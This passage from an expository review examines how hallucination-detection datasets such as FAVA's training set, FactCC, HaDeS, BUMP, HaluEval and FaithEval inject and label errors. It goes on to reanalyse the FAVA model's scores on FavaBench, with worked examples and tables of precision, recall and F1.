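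The paper's main illustration shows why this design makes sense. The injector adds a sentence to a blog article about Messi, saying that he trains with his physical therapist every Wednesday. Nobody can prove that he doesn't, but the article was supposed to use only the gold passage, which doesn't mention a therapist, so the sentence is unsupported by construction. The rule would also be right when FAVA checks a text if FAVA always had the document the text came from.

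In practice, FAVA's references are whatever the search returns. The project's retrieval guide uses a copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word pieces, so a search can find the right article but miss the piece that supports a true statement. That statement then looks to the detector just like the sentence about the therapist.

Suppose a chatbot correctly writes that *Solvalou* appeared in arcades in 1991. If none of the five references gives a release date, a detector that follows the rule will label the sentence unverifiable. If the chatbot mentions a real but obscure magazine award, the detector may label it invented and suggest deleting it. Such labels make up nearly 30% of the training errors, so the detector has been trained on about 30,000 examples that treat missing support as an error.

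A missing page could also cause false corrections. In training, the references contain the right value for every replaced entity, so if the search finds only a piece about the 2009 re-release, the detector may change a correct 1991 to 2009. The four extra paragraphs in each training example should reduce this risk, since they contain names and dates that the detector has to ignore. Opinions should be largely unaffected, because the detector can recognize them by their wording.

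A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A detector checks 100 statements, 80 true and 20 false, and flags every statement that lacks support. It catches all 20 false ones.

| True statements whose support the search finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in training) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 8 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 24 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.33 |

Nothing in the training data would reveal the problem, because every example belongs in the top row.

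Whether flagging a true but unsupported statement is a false alarm also depends on the evidence. Taken literally, FAVA's definition of an unverifiable statement makes the flag correct. But FavaBench's annotators had the top ten Google results, while the model has five paragraphs from Wikipedia. If a news site confirms a claim and those paragraphs do not, the annotators will accept the claim and the model may flag it.

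The idea that the FAVA model learned this rule is an inference from how its data was made, and the available evidence addresses only part of it. Mishra and colleagues varied the references the model was given when it edited biographies written by another chatbot. They scored the edited texts with FActScore, which estimates the share of a text's facts that Wikipedia supports. The score was 47.0 with the top five search results and 50.1 when the introduction to the person's own article replaced one of them. The right page helps, but better corrections and fewer false alarms would both raise this score, so it can't show which of them changed.

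Missing pages seem to be a common problem with this kind of text. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) ran a different checking tool, which retrieves its own evidence, on FavaBench's inputs and traced most of the tool's errors to failed retrieval.

Tan and colleagues found that every model they tested on FAVA's data had higher recall than precision at finding faulty sentences, so false alarms outnumbered missed errors. They take this as a sign that the models tend to edit correct text. This tendency would fit the rule, but the pattern also appeared in o3, an OpenAI model they had not trained on such data, so FAVA's choice of references can't be the whole explanation.

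Models without this training can make the opposite mistake and accept claims that the source doesn't mention. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) tested seven language models on claims about court decisions. GLM-4.7 accepted only 1.18% of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 9.55% of those that the decision did not mention. When the whole source is available, as in this task, a detector that has learned to treat missing support as an error could do better.

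A direct test would train a second model on the same passages but leave the gold passage out of some examples, then compare how often the two models flag true statements when the supporting page is missing. But if the true sentences in those examples stay untagged and the injected ones stay tagged, the references no longer distinguish them. The model would have to rely on what it learned in its original training or on traces of the injector's style, and relying on style would be worse than the problem the change was meant to fix. A safer choice would be to label both true and injected statements "not enough evidence" whenever the references don't show whether they are true.

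## What other ways are there to insert an error, and how is the label checked?

FAVA used language models to insert errors one at a time, each of a chosen type. Other datasets use fixed rules, human editors or models given a different task, and some change the evidence instead of the text. The method determines how much the dataset's builders know about the result before anyone checks it. The table applies six methods to a sentence from a news report: "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta and areas even further south."

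| Method | Result | What the builder knows before checking |
|---|---|---|
| A rule adds "not" | Snow wasn't predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta … | The sentence contradicts the original. |
| A model refills a blanked-out word | Snow was forecast later in the weekend for Atlanta … | One word has changed. |
| A person makes a small edit | … for Atlanta and areas even further north. | Someone meant it to be wrong. |
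| A model writes several false answers and picks the most plausible | What was predicted for Atlanta? Sleet. | A model meant it to be wrong. |
| A model rewrites the article to predict rain | The sentence stays the same. | The article should no longer support it. |
| A model inserts linked errors | A heatwave was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta and even hotter areas further south. | "Even hotter" depends on "heatwave". |

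The sentence and its negated version come from the FactCC project described below. The other results are illustrations.

### Swaps and negation by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC to find mistakes in news summaries. Their program picks a random sentence from a CNN or Daily Mail article. The article obviously supports a sentence copied from it, so the seed needs no checking. Four rules then produce errors:

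| Rule | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a name for another in the article | Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday … | Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday … |
| Swap a number or date | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Swap a pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Add or remove "not" after an auxiliary verb | Snow was predicted … | Snow wasn't predicted … |

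If every correct example were an exact copy, a detector could flag anything that differed from the article. So the program also makes correct paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back. It then duplicates or deletes random words in all the examples, because summarisation models make similar mistakes.

This produced 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them labelled incorrect, at almost no cost. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on these examples and tested it on 503 sentences they had hand-labelled from real model-written summaries. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect sentences, was 74.15%. The same model trained on existing datasets for logical inference or fact checking scored about 52%, barely above chance.

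The rules can fail in several ways. The name rule treats people, places and organisations as one group, so it replaced a football coach's name with "Bordeaux". A detector can reject that sentence without checking it against the article. A swap can also leave a sentence true. If the article lists Macon among the places expecting snow, replacing "Atlanta" with "Macon" creates no error.

A "correct" label can also be wrong. The paper's sample paraphrase changes "the picture" to "photos" and bribery "charges" to "allegations", yet it is still labeled "correct". Random deletion could also drop the word that a rule had changed, which would remove the error but not its label. Kryściński and colleagues report no human check of the training labels.

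Most of the trained model's mistakes involved errors of common sense. Summarisation models make these errors, but nobody has found a simple rule that produces them, so the training data contained none.

### Refilling a masked word

A language model can suggest replacements that fit the sentence better than a random name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, used this method to build HaDeS from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They left the first two sentences of each passage unchanged and hid words or whole names in the rest. BERT filled each gap with one of its ten most likely suggestions, excluding the original word. They made 20 versions of each passage and kept the one to which GPT-2, another language model, assigned the highest probability.

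The method guarantees fluent text but doesn't determine whether that text is true. In a passage about wartime Germany, BERT changed the meaning when it replaced a plan to "disarm" the SS with a plan "to directly attack" it, but not when it replaced labourers "working in" factories with labourers "employed by" factories. Between four and six people therefore compared each altered phrase with the original and voted on whether it was a hallucination.

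In the early rounds, annotators judged about 90% of the edits to be hallucinations, so roughly one in ten changed a word without creating an error. To get a more even split and harder examples, Liu and colleagues removed likely paraphrases, many obvious changes of name or date, and cases that a detector trained on earlier rounds could easily classify. Annotators reached a consensus on 86.12% of the 12,719 edits they labelled. The final dataset has 10,954 edits, of which 54.5% are labelled as hallucinations.

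A detector could still beat chance using only the part of speech, by flagging altered names and accepting altered verbs. Over 90% of the altered names are hallucinations, while about two thirds of the altered verbs are harmless, because many verbs have near-synonyms.

The label also covers problems other than falsehood. In one case, BERT altered a sentence about a meeting on the drug and alcohol problems of teenagers in a community, so that it referred to the problems of "many" in the community. Annotators labeled the altered sentence a "hallucination", though it may still be true, and the paper classes the case as incoherence or awkward wording.

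### Small edits by people

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers insert the errors. Each worker received a news article with its reference summary and added exactly one error to the summary, with as small an edit as possible. The original and edited summaries form a minimal pair, which differs in a single place. In one pair, a worker changed football clubs' quota of "homegrown" players to "foreign" players.

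BUMP has 889 pairs. For 693 of them, the worker had to insert an error of one of seven types, and for the other 196 the worker could choose any error. The freely chosen errors were often subtler. Told to make an entity error, one worker replaced the name of a woman who loves the 1960s with "Tim Horton". Another, free to choose, changed her record player to a black-and-white television, which is harder to spot because it also fits the 1960s theme.

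Minimal pairs allow two different tests of a metric, meaning a program that scores how well a summary agrees with its article. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the faulty summary gets the lower score. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, usually about another article. Chance is 50% on both. These are the results for three metrics on the 693 pairs with a required type:

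| Metric | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.2% |

BARTScore nearly always drops when an edit makes a summary worse, but its scores vary so much between summaries that no single cut-off separates good from bad. In practice, a detector has to classify a text without a corrected version to compare it with, so ROC AUC is closer to the real task. On the free-choice pairs, FactCC's consistency fell to 48.0%, no better than chance, which suggests that training on rule-made errors had not prepared it for the errors people write.

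People asked to insert one type of error sometimes insert another. Ma and colleagues checked every edit and found that 16% of the edits with a required type contained a different type of error. One worker, asked for an error of circumstance, raised the value of a drugs haul from $105 million to $250 million. Under BUMP's definitions, this is an entity error because the amount is not the time or place of an event.

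Another example in the paper may not be an error. In the reference summary, St Louis "was hit" on Tuesday by flash floods. The worker's version is "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods", which means much the same if read as a headline. Ma and colleagues corrected its type from extrinsic to intrinsic because the article contains the word "pummeled", but they still count it as a predicate error.

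### Choosing the most plausible false answer

People are slow at writing false answers, and a model's first attempt may be too obvious. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write two candidates and then choose between them. For one candidate, the prompt gave all the instructions at once, and for the other, a conversation taught them step by step. One sample question asks which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer is U.S. Highway 70.

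HaluEval has 30,000 false texts made this way, split evenly between question answering, dialogue and summarisation. It also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people, who found hallucinations in 977. The main finding is that ChatGPT, when shown either a right or a false text at random, judged 62.59% correctly in question answering and 58.53% in summarisation, although it had written the false ones itself. Adding relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy in question answering to 76.83%.

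The filter can make the label wrong. Its prompt asks ChatGPT to pick the answer that is best, correct and free of hallucination, but the method assumes that both candidates are false. If one is true, a filter that works well will choose it, and the dataset will record a true answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues say that the generated samples still need quality control.

Some of the low scores may also arise because ChatGPT applied a different standard from the one used for the labels. Of the 3,868 summaries that ChatGPT misjudged in the paper's error analysis, 3,106 came from a pattern that the paper describes as factually correct but in conflict with the context. A judge that checked summaries only against facts about the world would accept such a summary.

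Length is another clue. The prompt allowed a false answer about five more words than the right one, even when the right answer was a single word such as "Conservative". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in models' ordinary answers, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. In the PhantomDataset, which has 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured an average of 76.5 words for hallucinated answers and 35.0 for faithful ones. Dataset builders can test for this clue by measuring how well a program detects hallucinated answers from length alone.

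### Changing the evidence instead of the answer

An answer that nobody has edited carries no traces of editing. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, leave the question alone and have a language model rewrite or invent the document that goes with it. The benchmark has about 4,900 items of three kinds:

| Kind | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The question asks about commuters in Dallas in 2009, but the relevant figures are now for 2015. |
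| Inconsistent | 1,500 | One document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another calls it William Shakespeare. |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | A long passage explains that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats. |

Ming and colleagues gave these documents to 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and told them to answer from the documents alone, so any wrong answers are elicited errors. The best model from each developer scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three tasks combined, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. A builder could also turn an item into a test for detectors by pairing the new document with the old answer, which the document no longer supports.

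An error made by rewriting the source passage is an error only when the answer is judged against that passage, since "Wood is buoyant" stays true whatever the passage says. The rewriting can also leave traces in the passage instead of the answer, and a detector might learn to recognise the rewriting model's style there.

The rewriting must also be thorough, because one leftover sentence can still support the old answer. A separate language model therefore checked that the document supports the new answer and no other. Three people judged each inconsistent item, and the majority decided. Annotators agreed over 98% of the time on the unanswerable items.

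The counterfactual items had a simpler final check, which passes a document if it contains every word of the intended answer, so a passage stating that wood is *not* magnetic would also pass. Such passages were probably rare, because the check's results agreed almost perfectly with human judgement in a pilot.

### Errors that depend on one another

A model that wrongly describes apples in a picture may go on to describe the bowl they are in. The methods above mostly insert isolated errors, so they miss this pattern. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues insert linked errors into image captions. ZINA is also the name of their detector, and VisionHall is the dataset they made for it.

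OpenAI's o3-mini inserts errors of six types into captions that models wrote and annotators judged free of hallucinations. It also records which errors depend on others. A second pass checks these dependencies, because Wada and colleagues found that they often pointed to text that did not exist.

A program then builds a graph of the errors, with an arrow from each error to those that follow from it, and removes any loops. To make varied examples, it picks errors at random and removes them along with every error that depends on them. Otherwise the caption might not make sense, for example if the program restored the missing fruit but left the bowl "full of apples".

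VisionHall has 20,000 of these synthetic captions, plus 6,854 captions from twelve models in which 211 annotators marked natural errors. The two sets differ in the mix and length of their errors, though Wada and colleagues call them similar. Wrong attributes, such as colours, make up 31.1% of the natural errors but only 15.8% of the inserted ones, and inserted errors are shorter on average in all six types.

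ZINA reached an F1 of 45.15 at finding the natural errors and labeling their types, compared with 29.37 for GPT-4o with a prompt. Wada and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to combining synthetic data with a two-step design, in which one model finds the errors and another reviews them. A single model with the same training budget scored 21.91. Their main ablations each remove or replace one part of the system but keep the graph, so they do not show whether linking the errors helped.

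### How a label can be wrong

Wrong labels can favour a detector that recognises the injector's style over one that checks facts. Suppose a test set has 100 altered sentences and their 100 originals, but ten of the altered sentences are still true and five of the originals were already false. A perfect fact checker flags 90 altered sentences and five originals, so its measured recall is 0.90, its precision is 90/95 = 0.95 and its F1 is 0.92. A detector that recognises the injector's style and checks no facts could flag all 100 altered sentences and none of the originals, for an F1 of 1.00.

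| What went wrong | Example | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered sentence is still true | "predicted" becomes "forecast" | A test of whether the two versions mean the same, then a check against the evidence |
| The error belongs to another type | BUMP's $250 million as a circumstance error | A person compares the edit with the definitions |
| The seed was already wrong | A reference summary that misreports its article | Someone checks the seed before insertion |
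| The edit creates a second contradiction | A cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 was "born" in 1992 | A reader looks for the error without the evidence |

The cyclist example comes from HaDeS, where BERT replaced "died" with "born". HaDeS labels only that word as an error, but the change also makes the racing dates impossible. A detector can catch the contradiction without looking anything up, but if it marks the dates instead of the word, it loses points for a reasonable answer. Linked errors, as in VisionHall, or a rule that nothing else in the text may mention the altered fact would avoid this.

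Errors in the seed affect some measures more than others. Ma and colleagues admit that some of BUMP's reference summaries may already be unfaithful, but point out that adding an error always makes a summary worse. That argument holds for the consistency scores, which compare the two versions, but not for ROC AUC, which counts every reference summary as correct. They did avoid the BBC summaries, in which Maynez and colleagues had found a lot of unsupported material.

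### What each check can miss

Liu and colleagues' equivalence test turned the original and replacement text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and dropped the edit if their similarity was above 0.9. Opposites can also score high, since "was predicted" and "wasn't predicted" share most of their words and their topic, so the test may drop a real error. It would also keep a change from "Atlanta" to "Macon" because the meaning has changed, even if the new sentence is still true. Detecting that requires comparing the sentence with the evidence.

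Format rules are easy to apply to the whole dataset. They can reject an untagged edit or a link to a missing phrase, but like FAVA's filter, they can't show that an edit is false.

Several models can also check each label, which helps most if they make different mistakes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels, including those of seven language models, with human labels on 900 answers from smaller models. It finds a mistake that models tend to share. The human labels follow the world standard, but an automatic judge may apply the source standard and treat the short reference answer as the source.

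If the reference gives only the highway, a judge that applies the source standard will label the answer "U.S. Highway 60, which runs through Kentucky" a hallucination, even though it is correct. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, and every automatic method agreed with a human annotator much less. Asking the judge about factual correctness improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model. Adding more judges with the wrong prompt would mostly repeat the same mistake.

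Repeated flags are somewhat more reliable than single ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 statements that a verifier had flagged in natural answers, and found that 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's own errors. Of the items flagged in all four arms of the experiment, 56.4% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in one arm. The other 43.6% of unanimous flags were wrong or due to differences between sources or editions.

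Human review works much better when reviewers can see the original text. Liu and colleagues first tried to label text written by GPT-3, but annotators struggled to agree without an original. When they could compare each passage with its original in HaDeS, agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. FactCC's test set had no such originals, and Kryściński and colleagues stopped using crowd workers to label it because the labels were too unreliable. They cite earlier work on a similar task in which kappa reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example.

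Every injected error comes with the original sentence, so people can review it quickly and consistently. But reviewers may confirm only that the meaning changed. They also need the evidence to establish that the new sentence is false.

### Measured rates of label error

Few builders publish an error rate, and the published ones measure different things:

| Dataset | What the figure measures | Rate | What happened to these cases |
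|---|---|---|---|
| BUMP | Edits of a different type from the one requested | 16% | The researchers corrected the type. |
| HaDeS | Early edits that created no hallucination | about 10% | They could serve as correct examples. |
| HaDeS | Labelled edits without a consensus | 13.9% | The researchers dropped them. |
| FAVA training set | Inserted errors that were invalid, in 50 passages | up to 17% | No step removed similar cases from the full set. |
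| VidHalLoc | Wrong type, in a sample | 1.25% | The figure comes from an audit of the finished data. |

The BUMP and HaDeS figures describe the raw material, so the finished datasets should be cleaner. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) introduced VidHalLoc, a set of 2,000 adversarial samples of errors about videos. Its label accuracy ranged from 93% for the worst of the eight error types to 100% for five of them.

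Labels on natural errors are not perfect either. In a check of 539 labelled sentences from *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a dataset of image captions written by models, 97% of the labels were right. So careful checking can make the labels on injected errors about as accurate as human labels on natural ones.

Careful checking takes a lot of work, and mistakes do less harm in a training set than in a test set. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained its detectors on about 90,000 synthetic samples covering 11 types of hallucination and had a separate test set of 2,248 samples carefully annotated.

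## How did FAVA do on errors that models made themselves?

Mishra and colleagues trained the FAVA model on inserted errors but tested it on errors that models made themselves. Their test set, FavaBench, contains three chatbots' answers to ordinary questions, with the errors labeled by people. The FAVA model did better overall than prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it still missed about half of the errors. More than half of its flags had the wrong error type or were on correct sentences.

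### What FavaBench contains

The benchmark has 200 prompts, 50 from each of four sources:

| Source | How the researchers chose or made the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, a collection of chatbot conversations | GPT-4 judged which ones need knowledge of the world. | Can you tell me how tall the burj khalifa is? |
| No Robots, a collection of instructions | They took open questions. | When was Samsung founded? |
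| The researchers themselves | They wrote instructions that need more reasoning and knowledge. | Explain the differences between New York cheesecakes and Basque cheesecakes in detail. |
| WebNLG, a dataset of structured facts | A template turned the facts into requests. | Explain A.C. Cesena, including information about ground, league. |

ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) and Meta's Llama2-Chat 7B and 70B answered every prompt, giving 600 answers in total. Twenty students labelled them after 45 minutes of training, with two students to each answer. They found at least one hallucination in 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 64.9% of the 70B model's and 70.2% of the 7B model's. Answers to the No Robots questions had fewer errors, perhaps because many of those questions are about well-known facts.

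Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on 902 annotated passages, which is more than the 600 answers. They probably counted each student's annotation separately, so some answers would appear twice, possibly with different labels. Other researchers use smaller portions of the data, so scores from different papers cover different sets of answers. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes 460 passages from ChatGPT and the 70B model, and Huang and Lane test on 261.

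### Why some papers call it synthetic

Belikova and Rykov list FavaBench under synthetic data and write that it "injects controlled factual errors", which is true only of the FAVA training set.

The two datasets are easy to confuse because one paper introduced both and other researchers call either of them "FAVA". Tan and colleagues report results "on FAVA" to mean the passages with inserted errors, while Sawczyn and colleagues use "the FAVA dataset" to mean the labelled chatbot answers. Readers can usually tell the datasets apart by size. The training set has about 35,000 pairs of faulty and corrected passages, while FavaBench has a few hundred answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2.

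### How the scoring works

For each sentence, the labels record which of the six error types it contains. The detector makes the same six yes-or-no decisions. For each type t:

precision = sentences that both detector and annotator mark with t / sentences the detector marks with t

recall = sentences that both detector and annotator mark with t / sentences the annotator marks with t

The formula in the paper has a different numerator, which counts every sentence where the detector and the label agree, including sentences that both leave unmarked. If an answer has 12 sentences and one entity error, a detector that flags only the faulty sentence agrees with the labels 12 times and makes one flag, so the formula gives a precision of 12. Precision can't exceed 1, so the numerator must be meant to count only correct flags.

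Mishra and colleagues score whole sentences because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. The detector therefore gets full credit even if it marks the wrong words, as long as it gives the right error type in the right sentence. Two entity errors in one sentence also count as one.

### Results by type

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. "ChatGPT + search" received the top five documents from the same search model that FAVA uses, while GPT-4 received none.

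| Type | ChatGPT's answers: FAVA model | ChatGPT + search | GPT-4 | Llama 70B's answers: FAVA model | ChatGPT + search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 54.5 | 28.1 | 38.6 | 57.3 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Relation | 25.0 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 60.0 |
| Contradictory | 66.7 | 25.5 | 17.9 | 27.7 | 24.0 | 21.2 |
| Invented | 16.7 | 5.4 | 22.2 | 52.2 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Subjective | 70.5 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
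| Unverifiable | 35.3 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 25.0 |
| **Printed average** | 48.1 | 24.4 | 34.2 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 42.5 |
| **Mean of the six rows** | 44.8 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 41.1 | 21.1 | 29.9 |

The last two rows should be the same, because the paper defines the overall score as the mean of the six F1 scores. The printed average seems instead to come from pooling all the types before calculating F1, which gives common types more weight. For ChatGPT without search, the pooled precision of 13.0 and recall of 33.6 give an F1 of 18.8, which matches the printed average. For the FAVA model, the same calculation gives 46.6 and 46.4, close to the printed 48.1 and 47.2.

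FAVA's lead over GPT-4 depends on which average is used. On the 70B model's answers, the lead is 4.7 points on the printed average and 11.2 on the plain mean. GPT-4 was almost as good as FAVA at finding entity errors, the most common type, but much worse at finding most other types.

Some of the FAVA model's scores also disagree with the precision and recall in the paper's appendix. These are the four large differences:

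| Answers from | Type | Printed F1 | F1 from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | entity | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| ChatGPT | contradictory | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | invented | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 70B | subjective | 31.3 | 67.0 |

The last one may be a copying error, since FAVA's subjective score on the 7B model's answers is 31.25. If all the recalculated scores are used, FAVA's means across the six types are 41.3 and 43.9, still well ahead of the other models. It is much less certain which types FAVA detects best. Mishra and colleagues describe invented and unverifiable statements as its weak points, because checking them can require searching many documents. But on the 70B model's answers, its lowest score is for contradictory statements in both sets of figures.

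The scores for some types may also depend on very few sentences. On ChatGPT's answers, FAVA scored 16.7 for invented statements, with a precision of 10.0% and a recall of 50.0%. ChatGPT without search had the same recall and a precision of 6.7%. These figures would result if the test contained two invented sentences and each system found one of them, FAVA with ten flags and ChatGPT with 15.

The paper doesn't print the counts, so larger numbers in the same proportions could also fit. But FAVA's recall for four other types on these answers also matches simple fractions: 1/3 for relation errors, 3/4 for contradictory, 2/3 for subjective and 3/7 for unverifiable statements. That would be an odd coincidence if there were dozens of examples of each type. If the test had only two invented sentences, one more correct flag in place of a wrong one would have doubled the score from 16.7 to 33.3.

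### Which comparisons are fair

ChatGPT with search is the closest comparison to FAVA because both had the same kind of evidence. FAVA beat it by 23.7 points on ChatGPT's answers and 19.4 on the 70B model's. But FAVA had trained on about 35,000 examples of this task, while ChatGPT had only a prompt with definitions and two worked examples. The gap therefore shows that training for the task helped. Testing whether injected errors make good training data would require comparing them with other training data.

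The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair because Mishra and colleagues left out GPT-4 with search due to its cost. Search raised ChatGPT's average by 5.6 points on its own answers and by 3.7 points on the 70B model's answers. With the same gains, GPT-4 would have reached 39.8 and 46.2, the second only one point behind FAVA.

FAVA may also have done better on FavaBench because the answers came from models related to it or its training data. The ChatGPT version that wrote a third of the answers also wrote FAVA's seed passages and inserted most of its training errors. Llama2-Chat 7B, the model that FAVA started from, wrote another third, and the 70B model from the same family wrote the rest. FavaBench has no answers from an unrelated model, so it can't be used to measure how much this mattered.

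### Finding any error

A simpler test asks only whether a sentence contains an error of any type. It includes another baseline, FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each against a chosen Wikipedia article. The F1 scores are:

| Detector | ChatGPT's answers | Llama 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| ChatGPT + search | 64.8 | 72.8 |
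| FActScore | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| FAVA model | 79.6 | 80.3 |

FAVA's advantage over ChatGPT with search came from fewer false alarms. In answers written by ChatGPT, ChatGPT with search caught 93.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 49.7% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. FAVA caught 90.0%, and 69.1% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

People also checked the output directly. Mishra and colleagues took 50 outputs each from FAVA and from ChatGPT with search, hid which system had produced them, and had annotators judge every flag and edit:

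| System | Flags per passage | Correct flags | Correct edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT + search | 1.9 | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| FAVA model | 2.4 | 55.7% | 63.5% |

About 67 of FAVA's 120 flags were correct, compared with about 23 of ChatGPT's 95, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The check doesn't cover errors that neither system flagged.

FAVA's 55.7% is higher than its precision against the FavaBench labels, which was 40.1% on ChatGPT's answers and 46.1% on the 70B model's. The original annotators may have missed some errors that FAVA found. People may also be more willing to accept a flag they are shown than to flag the same text themselves.

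### Correcting the errors

For editing, Mishra and colleagues used a different set of natural errors, in biographies by ChatGPT and two sizes of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The table gives the FActScore results before and after editing:

| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT + search | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B + search | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
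| FAVA model | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets of biographies. ChatGPT with search made ChatGPT's own biographies less accurate. About half of FAVA's 9.3-point gain on Alpaca 13B came from better evidence, mainly from adding the introduction of the person's Wikipedia article and putting the most relevant passages closest to the text.

An editor can raise the score by deleting unsupported facts instead of correcting them. If a biography contains ten facts and Wikipedia supports six of them, deleting two of the unsupported ones raises the score from 60% to 75%. FAVA deletes invented, subjective and unverifiable statements by design, so some of its gain probably comes from deletion.

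### How common each type is

The paper's main text and appendix disagree about the share of every error type in FavaBench. The main text has separate figures for each model, and the appendix has one set for all the human-annotated data. The last column shows the training set:

| Type | ChatGPT | Llama 7B | Llama 70B | Appendix | FAVA training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 42.7% | 48.6% | 55.7% | 28.4% | 21.2% |
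| Relation | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 19.9% |
| Contradictory | 18.9% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| Invented | 14.2% | 17.4% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Subjective | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 20.2% | 14.1% |
| Unverifiable | 9.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 40.3% | 14.9% |

The appendix's figures can't come from any mixture of the three models' errors, because the appendix's share of unverifiable statements is four times the highest share for any of the models. The two accounts also differ from each other more than the training set differs from either. Turning ChatGPT's mix of error types into the appendix's would mean changing the type of 41% of the errors, compared with 25% to turn the training mix into ChatGPT's and 39% to turn it into the appendix's.

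The appendix may describe an earlier or partial round of annotation. It mentions ten undergraduate annotators, whereas the main text mentions ten undergraduates and ten graduate students. Its sample answers also come from only three of the four prompt sources. The paper's introduction may use the appendix's count too, since it gives the share of errors other than entity errors as over 60%. That share is 71.6% in the appendix but 51.7% in the main text's breakdown.

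The main text and the appendix both show that relation errors are much rarer in natural text than in the training set, but their figures for unverifiable statements differ. The training set has too many of these according to the main text and far too few according to the appendix. Anyone who wants to match a training set to natural errors should first recount the types in the released annotations.

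### Newer detectors on the same answers

Researchers have since run newer detectors on FavaBench, but the answers still come from 2023 models. Huang and Lane gave each answer a fresh set of documents that GPT-5 had retrieved, and ignored the error types. They scored how well each detector found the wrong words (span F1) and the wrong sentences (sentence F1):

| Detector | Span F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|
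| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth's natural errors | 0.327 | 0.437 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| FAVA model | 0.235 | 0.392 |

Huang and Lane call FAVA's result surprisingly weak for its own benchmark. It is also about half of the 0.80 that Mishra and colleagues reported for finding faulty sentences, but the two scores are calculated differently. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each answer and then take the average, so an answer without errors appears to score 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything.

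About 35% of the answers in the full benchmark contain no errors. If the same is true of the 261 that Huang and Lane used, a program that never flags anything would score about 0.35, which is higher than every span score in the table. Those scores therefore don't show whether any of the detectors is useful.

The new documents could also change which answers are right, because what GPT-5 found may support a claim that the students couldn't verify in 2023. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* makes the related point that scores on FavaBench measure accuracy relative to a chosen set of documents.

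Reasoning did not improve GPT-5-mini's span F1 on FavaBench (0.261 without it and 0.260 with it), although it raised the model's average over all six tasks that Huang and Lane tested from 0.425 to 0.498. Wrong labels or unsuitable documents could explain the lack of improvement, because more reasoning would not fix either. GPT-5.4 examined the errors that GPT-5-mini had missed across all the datasets and attributed 64% of them to the human labels. Nobody checked these judgements by hand, and there is no separate figure for FavaBench.

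Sawczyn and colleagues tried a method that uses no documents. They had the original chatbots answer each prompt 20 more times, assuming that a model repeats true facts more consistently than made-up ones. (The March 2023 version of ChatGPT was no longer available, so they used the November version.) Llama 3.1 70B extracted the facts from each answer, and a program counted how many of the 20 new answers contained the same fact.

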